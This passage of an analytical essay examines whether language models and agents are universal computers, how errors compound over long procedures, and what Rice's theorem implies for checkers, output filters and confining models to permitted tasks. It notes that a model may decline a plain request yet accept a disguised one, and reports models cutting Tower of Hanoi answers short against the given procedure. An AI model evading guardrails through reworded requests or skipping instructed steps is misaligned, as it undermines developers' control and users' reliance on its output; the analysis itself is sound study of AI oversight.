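The same paper proves that systems far simpler than Gemini, such as n-gram models, are universal under this method. An n-gram model is a table that lists which word comes next after each short sequence of words, and people used such tables long before neural networks could generate text. Because each of the 2,027 rules looks at only two symbols, a table with 2,027 lines can do everything Gemini did in this test. Knowing that a system is universal therefore tells us very little about how capable or dangerous it is. Gemini differs from the table in how people can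 program it. The table's rules are built in, and a user would have to encode any program for U₁₅,₂, while Gemini got the rules from a prompt and can get others the same way.

Schuurmans and colleagues expect almost all current language models to pass the same test, but they tried only this one, and other models would probably need their own prompts. They also conjecture that a model with random weights is almost certainly universal already, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. Liu, Andoni and Hsu's theorem on random transformers does not prove this conjecture, because the program in their result is in the embedding table, not in the text.

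### One model or a family of models

Writers often leave out these conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, has a section headed "Transformers are Turing-complete", which bases that claim on the transformer architecture's ability to simulate a Turing machine. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object to claims of this kind in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour made a similar objection in a 2024 blog post.

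They object that most of the proofs let the context window, the numerical precision or both grow with the length of the input. A real model's window and precision are fixed, so a long enough input would require a different model. In their view, the proofs describe a family of models and do not show that any single member is Turing-complete.

They compare this to electronic circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one that tests whether ten-digit numbers are prime cannot test twenty-digit ones. If a Turing machine solves a problem in time T(n), then for every input length n there is a circuit of size at most a constant times T(n)² that solves it for inputs of that length. This limits how large the circuits need to be, but it does not make any one circuit universal.

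Γ is on their list too, since its window and its precision both have to grow with the text. The objection is weaker for Γ than the word "family" suggests, because Γ has the same weights at every length and only its working space grows, much as one might add memory to a computer without replacing the processor. Programmers make the same allowance for memory when they call Python Turing-complete. However, the user of a deployed language model cannot lengthen its window the way a computer's owner can buy more memory, so the extra memory has to come from somewhere else.

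### What happens to text that no longer fits

Cui and colleagues therefore analyse a fixed system made up of a transformer T, a decoding rule D and a context manager C. At each step, C selects up to N tokens from the stored text, where N is the length of the window. T computes a probability for every possible next token, D picks one, and C updates the stored text. T, D and C stay the same throughout, and only the stored text can grow.

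They allow C only simple operations, such as removing tokens from the front of the text or adding them to the end. Otherwise the context manager might do the computing itself. Even with this restriction, the same transformer can have very different powers depending on C:

| What the context manager does | Memory for the computation | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | Fixed, however long the input | At most that of a finite automaton |
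| Adds one token at the end and removes one from the front | Proportional to the input | That of a Turing machine with linear space |
| Adds one or two tokens at the end and removes one from the front | Unlimited | That of any Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Unlimited | That of any Turing machine |

The last two rows show the arrangements from 2024 and 2023. In the second row, the stored text stays the same length because the system removes a token for every one it adds. Such a system can run any computation in "linear space", meaning any that needs no more memory than a fixed multiple of the input's length. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a two-token window is enough for this.

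A system limited to linear space has only as much memory as its input takes up, but a user can give it more by adding filler to the input. With enough filler added in advance, the system can finish any program that eventually stops.

Summarising is a much stricter limit, and it is common in practice. The coding assistants Gemini CLI from Google, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic have commands that replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the system reads until the window is almost full and then writes a summary. It permanently discards the original text and continues with the summary and the next part of the input.

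Such a system cannot recognise palindromes of unlimited length. Suppose the input is a string of 0s and 1s, then the sign #, then a second string, and the task is to check whether the second string is the first reversed. The input 001#100 passes, and 011#100 does not. When the system reaches the #, its only record of the first string is what the window contains.

A window of fixed size has a fixed number S of possible contents. There are 2ᵏ different strings of k digits, so once 2ᵏ is greater than S, at least two different strings x and y must leave the window with the same contents. The system will then behave identically whether it began with x or with y. If it correctly accepts x followed by # and x backwards, it will also accept y followed by # and x backwards, which is wrong. This is true however the system summarizes what it has read, because the argument depends only on the number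 of possible contents. For similar reasons, the system cannot check whether two strings of unlimited length are identical or whether a long addition is correct.

### How many contexts a model has

For a real model, S is enormous. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million. Each of the million positions can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of full contexts is

100,000^1,000,000 = (10⁵)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000.

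Counting shorter contexts as well hardly changes the total. It is less than 2ᵏ only when k is more than about 16.6 million, so the proof guarantees errors on palindromes only when each half is longer than that. Any existing model would fail on much shorter palindromes, but because of poor summaries or faulty comparisons rather than a lack of room.

At temperature zero and without outside memory, a model amounts to a finite table with one line for each of these contexts, which in principle removes the undecidability in premise 4. But nobody could go through the table, because the number of lines has 5,000,001 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at around 10⁸⁰, has only 81.

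A choice among 10^5,000,000 possibilities holds 16.6 million bits of information, or about two megabytes, so the model on its own is like a computer with a small memory. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory is also finite, with roughly 10^20,000,000,000 possible memory states. A small memory does not make a computer easy to confine to a few tasks. The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, had 64 kilobytes and ran thousands of different programs.

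This suggests a slightly different way to picture the model as a processor, with the context window as working memory and external files as the disk. A proof by Li and Wang (2025), which Cui and colleagues include in their survey, fits this picture well because it needs only constant precision and a window about as long as the memory the computation uses. But the picture leaves out the context manager. An ordinary processor can read from any address in memory, while a model can read only what the context manager puts in the window.

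### Single models and agents

A model on its own faces another obstacle besides its fixed window. Qiao and colleagues (September 2026) find that even if a transformer could read a text of any length, it would become less sensitive to its input as the text got longer. They prove that a transformer with fixed precision, even with a chain of thought, eventually fails on the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, where every extra "+ 1" changes the answer. With limited precision, the numbers that encode a token's position eventually repeat, and the attention that a single token receives can become so small that it rounds to zero.

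Unlimited precision does not solve the whole problem. If someone changes one token, other than the last, in a text of n tokens, the output of a transformer with L layers changes by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the network. For long texts this approaches zero, although changing a single digit in a long sum can change the answer completely. If the right token has to beat its rivals by some fixed margin, the transformer must therefore fail on long enough inputs. Under greedy decoding any margin will do, however small, so this argument does not apply. That case is covered by the theorem about randomly trained transformers, which needs further conditions.

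The demonstration with Gemini is consistent with this, because the Lag system never shows the model more than the system prompt and two symbols. The network's input therefore stays short while the stored string grows.

The agent that Qiao and colleagues propose works on the same principle. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to continue, another computes the Turing machine's next step, and simple tools read and write the memory. A single transformer with suitable prompts can do both. In their proof, they construct a separate agent for each Turing machine, and machines with more states require wider networks, as in the older proof by Pérez and colleagues. But some Turing machines are universal, so the agents built for them can run any program.

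They also tested models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, a single model received the whole expression and could reason in writing before it answered. In the other, the model acted as an agent that chose the next operation and calculated its result, while software stored the expression and replaced each completed operation with its value. The software did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on mistakes. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

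Over all the expressions, GLM4.5-air got 72.92 per cent correct alone and 83.38 per cent as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. The experiment shows that these models, which are small or medium-sized by current standards, calculate more reliably when something else keeps track of the intermediate results. It does not test the theorems about unlimited length, because an expression with 30 operators fits easily into the context window of any of these models.

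Many agents have a more powerful tool than a notebook. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python code, the system is Turing-complete whatever transformer it uses. The Python interpreter does the computing, and the model only has to pass it the program.

### Which deployed systems satisfy premise 2

Premise 2 holds only in a limited sense for a chat model without tools or outside memory. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may summarise the older text or drop it, and either way the original does not return to the window. The system's memory is therefore never larger than the window. The system can accept a description of any program, but it can finish running the program only if everything it has to remember fits into about two megabytes. The Lag arrangement would remove this limit, but Schuurmans and colleagues note that the literature does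 not usually consider feeding a model this way.

An agent that can save notes to files and read them again satisfies the premise about as well as a laptop does. It can run any program as long as it has enough storage and the model makes no mistakes, though avoiding mistakes over a long run is harder than having enough storage. A coding assistant that summarises its conversation also satisfies the premise if it can write files, because it can look up what the summary left out.

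For an agent that can execute code, the premise is true, but the universal machine is the code interpreter rather than the language model. The developer chose to connect the interpreter and any external files, and could disconnect them. Without them, the model's only memory is its context window, so it is not universal in the strict sense. Removing them does little to limit the model's tasks, however, because many of the tasks a developer would want to forbid need hardly any memory, such as writing instructions for making a poison, which fit on a single page.

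## Where a prompt differs from a program

Unlike the universal machine U, a language model has limited memory and sometimes gets an instruction wrong. But it also goes beyond U, because a user can ask it for a translation without explaining how to translate. U's rule table contains no knowledge of any task, so the description on its tape has to spell out the whole procedure. These differences complicate premise 2, which holds that the model works like a universal machine.

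### How small errors add up

If a model carries out each step of a procedure correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result, then it completes t steps correctly with probability pᵗ. A model that gets 999 steps in every 1,000 right will therefore finish about 37 per cent of 1,000-step runs without an error, and about 1 in 22,000 runs of 10,000 steps. An ordinary processor that executed a billion instructions a second with the same error rate would make a million mistakes every second.

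Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The longest procedure that the model can complete with probability s has this many steps:

H = ln s / ln p

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99, 693 when p is 0.999 and 6,931 when p is 0.9999. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest manageable procedure ten times as long. A model's failure on long procedures is therefore weak evidence that the next generation of models will fail on them too.

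The formula also applies only to tasks where one error ruins the whole result. Much of what people ask of language models can tolerate some errors. For example, a letter with one clumsy sentence is still usable.

### Models that follow a stated procedure

In early 2023, it took some effort to make a model run a loop at all. Jojic and colleagues (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, prompted GPT-3-family models to execute several standard algorithms from computer science courses. One method was to show the model a record of the program running on one input, in a very repetitive format that the model could continue for a new input. On one program, this raised accuracy more than switching to the much stronger GPT-4 did.

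In the best-known experiment on longer procedures, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini handled small versions, began to fail at around eight disks, and solved almost none just beyond that size.

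For this puzzle and one other, Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm into the prompt. The prompt was now a program in the full sense, and the model only had to execute it. The results did not improve, and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed in a way that no interpreter would. The shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle, but the model got past move 100 with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

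Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests. Some versions of River Crossing, another of the puzzles, have no solution, and the models lost marks for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped listing moves without being told to, and one model's output gave brevity as the reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

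The objection about River Crossing is correct. The one about the Tower of Hanoi is less convincing, because by Lawsen's estimate the models had room to write out the solution for twelve disks, and they failed well before that. Writing the program shows that a model has the algorithm, but in the test that matters here, the prompt already supplied the algorithm and the model had to execute it. In Lawsen's version, an ordinary interpreter would execute it instead.

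Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether long answers caused the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. In River Crossing, however, the model solved versions with up to 100 pairs of travellers once the experimenters left out the impossible ones. The length of the answer can therefore explain only part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

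### Why accuracy collapses

When a model fails a puzzle, it may still be unclear whether it lost the plan or made a mistake carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues removed this doubt with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters name one or more words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

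In the first tests, models with 4 to 32 billion weights were given one word per turn and were not allowed to write out their reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

The error rate also rose during the run, contrary to the assumption behind pᵗ. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better but were just as prone to repeat the pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong.

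Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond about six. *Think Fast* (2026), which covers models as recent as GPT-5.4, gives a similar limit of five or six linked steps for models that must answer at once. With written reasoning, the numbers were far higher:

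| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. But addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order. A model has fewer shortcuts in a procedure where each step depends on the one before.

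Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the abruptness of the collapse. They find that independent errors fit their data poorly. In their account, attention is slightly off at every token, these deviations accumulate over the text, and the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that roughly counts the wrong tokens competing with the right one. When q is 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

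a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If accuracy is 50 per cent at some length, this formula gives 94 per cent at half that length and 16 per cent at twice that length. Independent errors would give 71 and 25 per cent. The formula thus produces a plateau followed by a steep drop, although nothing about the model changes at the point where the drop begins.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts to two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well and failed completely in one case. If they are right, success on short procedures is a poor guide to success on long ones, but a sudden collapse in performance does not mean that the model has lost the ability to follow the procedure.

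### Newer models, with and without an interpreter

In later tests, accuracy still falls as procedures get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models step-by-step arithmetic procedures, with lines such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂", and asked for the final value. On average, the models got 63 per cent of five-step procedures right and 20 per cent of 95-step ones. Accuracy fell further when a line referred to values from several lines back. Many wrong runs stopped early or returned no answer.

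These averages understate what the best systems can do, because several of the models were small. The scoring was also strict, requiring answers to match to three decimal places, and some procedures divided by zero or produced infinite values. But models with over 100 billion weights also lost accuracy on longer procedures. Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion, dropped more than 55 percentage points between the shortest procedures and the longest. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluation on nine puzzles that included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, also describes errors that compound as the Tower of Hanoi grows.

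*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two more recent models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each problem contains a hidden function made of many simple terms, whose value is 1 when an odd number of the terms are true. The model receives a list of the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to identify the next term. To do this, it must work out how the known terms affect each row and cancel their effect.

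About half the known terms are active in any row. With 15 known terms, the cancelling therefore takes about 240 small calculations, with 127 about 2,000, and with 255 about 4,000. A single slip gives the row the wrong value. Koplow and colleagues ran the test with and without a tool that executes code:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
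| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the bottom row were server errors. Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts, so at the two larger sizes the models alone did little or no better than chance.

This test measures more than execution, since the model also has to infer the missing term. But a follow-up with two smaller Qwen3 models points to execution as the obstacle. Koplow and colleagues let each model solve one problem with code, left the working program and its output in the conversation, switched off the interpreter and set the next problem. Accuracy stayed below 1 per cent even after three chances to revise the answer, although the conversation already contained a suitable program.

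### Correcting the errors from outside

An interpreter is one remedy. Another is to repeat each step and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no separate reasoning. In each call, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked it for one move and the resulting position. Software outside the model passed the new position to the next call.

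For every step, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If a single answer is correct with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9 per cent chance of completing all million moves. Without voting, the chance would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰. The actual run finished without an error, although one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

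The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer procedures are feasible too. But the method works only if someone can divide the task into small steps with one correct answer each, and if the model does not keep making the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues gave the model 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, errors did cluster on some steps, and discarding badly formatted answers helped there.

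A developer cannot rely on a model's mistakes to limit what people do with it. Without changing the weights, anyone who can write a short program around the model can reduce its errors, and anyone who can attach an interpreter can avoid most of them.

### Whether training produces general procedures

A model would need less correction if training had given it procedures that work at any length. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study an idealised learner that sees chains of thought up to a certain length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. They prove that, with a fixed set of tokens and the usual ways of marking positions, this learner is guaranteed to succeed on longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰, the class that also contains every problem transformers can solve without a chain of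 thought. A hand-built network like Γ can use a chain of thought to solve problems outside that class, but a network trained on short examples is not guaranteed to learn to do so.

One obstacle is finding the latest of several writes to the same cell. Γ does this by applying a tiny penalty to older tokens, and its designers set that penalty by hand. The other obstacle is copying long strings repeatedly.

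Kraus and colleagues get round both by changing the format of the chain of thought. Each cell of the tape has its own token as an address, and the text records changes in the cell's value instead of the value itself. If the record for a cell contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell must now hold 1. The model only has to count the changes, whatever their order. They prove that, with this format, the idealised learner can extend the simulation of any Turing machine to greater lengths, provided the set of tokens grows with the problem.

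In their experiments, small transformers trained from scratch on three tasks did not generalize to longer inputs with the ordinary format, but did better with the new one. Using the new format in prompts also improved existing models' answers. *The Imitation Game* (2025) describes a related training method in which the chains of thought imitate a Turing machine, with every loop written out as a flat sequence of steps.

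The theorem assumes an idealised learner that no company uses to train its models, and the proof establishes that failures occur at some lengths without identifying which. It still undermines the inference that a model which executes short programs correctly has learned to be an interpreter. The Python interpreter treats the ten-thousandth pass through a loop like the tenth because its programmers wrote it that way. Somebody has to test whether a trained model does the same, and the result may depend on how the program is laid out.

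### Requests that name a task

The prompt that made Γ invert a single bit used all fifteen of its tokens to describe the procedure. "Translate French to English" is four words long and contains no French vocabulary, no grammar and no method of translation, so all of these must come from the weights.

OpenAI presented GPT-3 as a system that learns a new task from a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned, since nobody could learn to translate from a few sentence pairs.

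They tested this on translation from French. On the larger of two model versions, a prompt with only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. Ten solved examples in OpenAI's format scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one task and an old model. With the smaller version of the model, ten examples did slightly better than the bare prompt, and the highest scores for both versions came from OpenAI's own test with 64 examples. The main point hardly depends on the scores, because a prompt of a few words is too short to contain a French dictionary.

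In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, the AI researcher François Chollet compares a language model to a database of millions of programs and a prompt to a search query. The database is continuous, so a slightly different query finds a program that behaves almost the same way. Changing one character of an ordinary computer program, however, can stop it from running or reverse what it does.

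Neither account covers every prompt. The 2,027 rules that Schuurmans and colleagues gave to Gemini were a real program, and so was Sinha and colleagues' word list, whose numbers were random and could not have come from training. Many prompts spell out part of the task and leave the rest to the weights. A company might describe its refund policy in detail and then ask for "a polite reply", relying on the weights for what counts as polite.

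The more a task depends on the model's weights rather than on instructions in the prompt, the less someone trying to limit the model can learn by reading the prompt. A checker can read a procedure that the prompt spells out. When the prompt only names a task, the checker can see the request but not what the model will produce, so inspecting prompts gives less information than inspecting programs.

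Developers can also control what knowledge goes into the weights. A user could still paste the missing chemistry into the prompt of Miotti's model, but would have to find the right material first, and someone who already has a complete recipe gains little from a model that can follow it. Leaving knowledge out of the weights, for instance by training on a narrow set of tasks, can therefore make a model less dangerous even if it still follows any procedure it receives.

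### Instructions without a fixed meaning

The definition of a programming language determines what each valid program does. If two Python interpreters produce different results for a line that the definition covers, at least one of them has a bug. English has no such definition. "Make this letter shorter" does not specify how much to cut or which parts matter, so two good editors would produce different letters.

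Reynolds and McDonell give an example in which even the task is unclear. They asked GPT-3 to translate French to English and put a French sentence after a colon. When this failed, the model most often continued with another French sentence, as if the passage to be translated were incomplete. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" or using quotation marks made the right reading more likely, but neither ruled out the wrong one. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, which makes this mistake much less likely, but what a user writes can still differ from what the user means.

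No definition specifies what a prompt will do, so people find good prompts largely by trial and error, even when the task is completely precise. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends the Gemini demonstration to Llama 4, a model from Meta, and reports a system prompt with which Llama 4 executes every rule of a universal Lag system. An automated search produced the prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback. A programmer who writes the same rules in Python can work out from the definition of the language that the program is right, whereas the evidence that the Llama 4 prompt works comes from testing every rule.

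A model can also depart from an instruction that it has apparently understood. The models that stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi to keep their answers short did what a sensible assistant might do, but an interpreter would be useless if it skipped the rest of a loop because the output was getting long. Refusal is more deliberate, since developers train models to decline certain requests, whereas U by definition runs every machine whose description it receives.

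A model's ability to decline a request seems to give developers a form of control that they lack over a universal machine. But a refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, and the same task can be worded in many ways, so a model might decline a plain request and accept a disguised one. Because a prompt has no fixed meaning, the model can take a user's purpose into account, but the user can also misrepresent that purpose.

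### Universality and the range of tasks

Premise 2 links the fact that a model accepts any instruction to the theory of universal machines. Being universal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to do such a wide range of tasks, so the link is not useful.

The Lag system with 2,027 rules shows why computational universality is not sufficient. In principle it can translate French, but only after someone has written a translation program, which might have to be about as large as a language model, and encoded it as a string of symbols. The system itself would only run that program, very slowly.

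A chat model that had no tools or outside memory and could never write more than one page would not be universal, because most computations need more room than that. It could still translate a letter, explain a contract, suggest a diagnosis or write a convincing message to trick someone out of a password, and each task would take one sentence to request.

| System | Universal? | What the user has to supply | Range of tasks |
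|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | A position | One |
| Lag system with unlimited storage | Yes | A complete program | Unlimited in principle, hardly any in practice |
| Chat model limited to one page | No | A request | Thousands |
| Agent with files and a code interpreter | Yes | A request | Thousands, including long exact calculations |

Universality concerns what a system can compute when someone else supplies the method. Regulators worry about what it can do for a user who does not have the method. Proving that a model is Turing-complete therefore does not show that it is dangerous, and a model whose memory is too small or error rate too high to be universal may still be dangerous.

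This weakens the argument's second step. The claim that a developer cannot limit a model to permitted tasks cannot rest on the model's likeness to U, because a page-limited chat model poses much of the same problem without being universal. Premise 1 still holds, and the argument can rely more on it. A model that attempts thousands of tasks on request, using knowledge its developer never catalogued, is hard to confine to a list of tasks even if every computation it performs is short.

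Premise 2 also still applies in practice to an agent with a code interpreter, because the agent can write a program nobody has seen before and the interpreter will execute it exactly. Anyone who wants to limit such an agent's tasks must also limit the programs it runs.

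## What Rice's theorem says about permitted tasks

The most direct way to limit an agent's programs would be a checker that examines each program before it runs and rejects any that would break the rules. A similar checker could screen prompts before they reach the model. According to premise 4, no such checker can be right about every program. This premise rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. People often claim it proves more than it does.

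### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem depends on Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. If such a procedure D existed, someone could write a program G that reads the text of any program p and uses D to check whether p stops when given its own text. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, D's output about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

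Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this to almost every other question about what a program computes. Write φ_p for the function that program p computes, which has no value for inputs on which p never stops. Let Q be a property that some of these functions have and others lack. Then the set

{p : φ_p has property Q}

is undecidable.

The theorem has two conditions. First, Q must depend only on the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have Q or both lack it. "Returns 0 for every input" meets this condition, but "is less than a hundred lines long" does not. Second, some programs must have Q and others must lack it, because a checker for a property that every program has can always answer yes.

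The usual proof turns a checker for Q into a checker for stopping. Take a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose it lacks Q. Some other program has Q, so choose one and call it b. Now suppose a procedure C decides Q. To find out whether a program a stops on an input i, write a new program t that does the following with its own input x:

1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Run b on x and return the result.

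If a stops on i, then t always reaches the second line and computes the same function as b, so t has Q. If a never stops on i, then t never gets past the first line and computes the same function as the program that runs forever, so t lacks Q. C's output for t therefore shows whether a stops on i. C needs only t's text, which we can write mechanically without running t. C would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist. If the program that runs forever has Q, the same proof works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged.

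Rice himself proved the theorem differently, using the sets of numbers that programs can list. Just after stating the result in plain words, he qualified it: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Rice's theorem concerns the results that a program returns, but a program can delete files without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for the sequence of actions that a program performs. The proof still works because t performs no action while it waits for a to stop. If b performs a forbidden action, t performs it too once a stops, and does nothing if a never stops. Rules about a program's actions are therefore just as undecidable as rules about its results.

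### A prompt that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742, Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. Suppose a company forbids its model to print the word "marzipan", and a user sends this prompt:

> Go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. For each one, look for two primes that add up to it. If you find an even number with no such pair, print "marzipan" and stop.

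Assume the model follows the prompt exactly and never runs out of memory. It will print the word if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and will search forever if the conjecture is true. To classify this prompt, a checker must therefore settle the conjecture. The prompt is short and its instructions are clear, but nobody knows whether the model will ever reach the last one.

The example comes from Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, where the program opens a safe instead of printing a word. He describes the conjecture as still open and cites searches that found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. When he ran the program, it passed every test, the longest of which ran for a million steps and covered every even number up to 2,000,004. For comparison, he wrote a program that opens the safe if it finds a square of one million or more, and the test detected this violation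 at step 1,001. A test can find only violations that occur within the steps it runs, so passing it shows nothing about later steps.

The Goldbach prompt on its own is decidable, although people sometimes call such examples undecidable. One of the two possible verdicts is correct, so a checker that stored that verdict as a fixed entry would classify the prompt correctly, though nobody yet knows which verdict it is. If a mathematician proved the conjecture, the company could add the prompt to its list of permitted ones.

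Checking is undecidable only when the checker must classify a whole family of prompts, such as "Run program a on input i. If it stops, print 'marzipan'." There is one such prompt for each pair of program and input, and a checker that classified all of them correctly would solve the halting problem.

### Three questions about models and prompts

Arguments that apply Rice's theorem to language models often treat three different questions as one:

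| Question | Answer for idealised models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will this prompt make a universal model break the rule? | No procedure is right about every prompt | Halting problem |
| Can any prompt make a universal model break the rule? | Yes, if the rule forbids some answer | Universality |
| Does this model keep to its task whatever the prompt? | No procedure is right about every model, but some models have a proof | Halting problem |

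Premise 4 applies most directly to a checker that judges individual prompts. Qiu and colleagues give a mechanical procedure for turning any program into a prompt for Γ. Applying it to "Run a on i, then output 1" produces one prompt for each program a and input i, so a perfect checker for Γ's prompts would solve the halting problem.

Amer and colleagues prove a more general version. They call a recipient of messages "instructable" if some mechanical translation turns every program into a message that makes the recipient carry out that program exactly. No procedure can decide which messages lead an instructable recipient to a harmful action. They were thinking of recipients of a model's output, but a universal model that reads a prompt also fits the definition. They stress that the recipient must carry out programs exactly and have unlimited time and memory, so their result is not about persuading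 people and does not automatically cover every agent that reads documents.

Whether any prompt at all can produce the forbidden output is a much easier question. Some program prints "marzipan", and a universal model runs every program, so some prompt makes it print "marzipan". This follows from the definition of universality, without Rice's theorem or the halting problem. By the same reasoning, a model that is universal in the strict sense can give any answer. If the company adds software that deletes "marzipan" from everything the model writes, the combined system never prints the word, and anyone who reads the software can see why.

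Universality implies only that a model can answer with any text that a program can produce. It does not give the model any means of acting, so no prompt will make a universal model send an email if it has no network connection.

Suppose a regulator wants a procedure that takes the description of any AI system and decides whether the system keeps to its task. For each program a, consider a system S_a whose only task is to talk about chess. When S_a receives a prompt of n characters, it runs a for n steps. If a has not stopped by then, S_a replies that it can only talk about chess. If a has stopped, S_a does whatever the prompt asks.

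If *a* stops after 1,000 steps, every prompt of at least 1,000 characters gets past the restriction. If *a* never stops, no prompt does. The regulator's procedure would therefore solve the halting problem. This argument adapts a proof by Amer and colleagues that no procedure can determine, for every output filter, whether it blocks everything it should. The result also covers idealised transformers, since Pérez and colleagues showed how to build one that simulates any given Turing machine.

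The regulator may still be able to judge many individual systems. For example, a one-line proof shows that a system keeps to its task if it gives every prompt the same refusal.

Premise 4 is about every program, but the conclusion of the five-premise argument is about one developer's model. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle for that developer, whether or not the model is universal. If the model is universal, the developer's claim that it will never give a certain answer is false for the elementary reason above. If it is not universal, the theorem leaves open whether someone can prove that it keeps to its task.

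Rice's theorem rules out leaving the model universal and putting a checker in front of it that admits every harmless prompt and rejects every harmful one. The theorem allows a checker that rejects every harmful prompt but may also reject some harmless ones.

### From harmful programs to forbidden text

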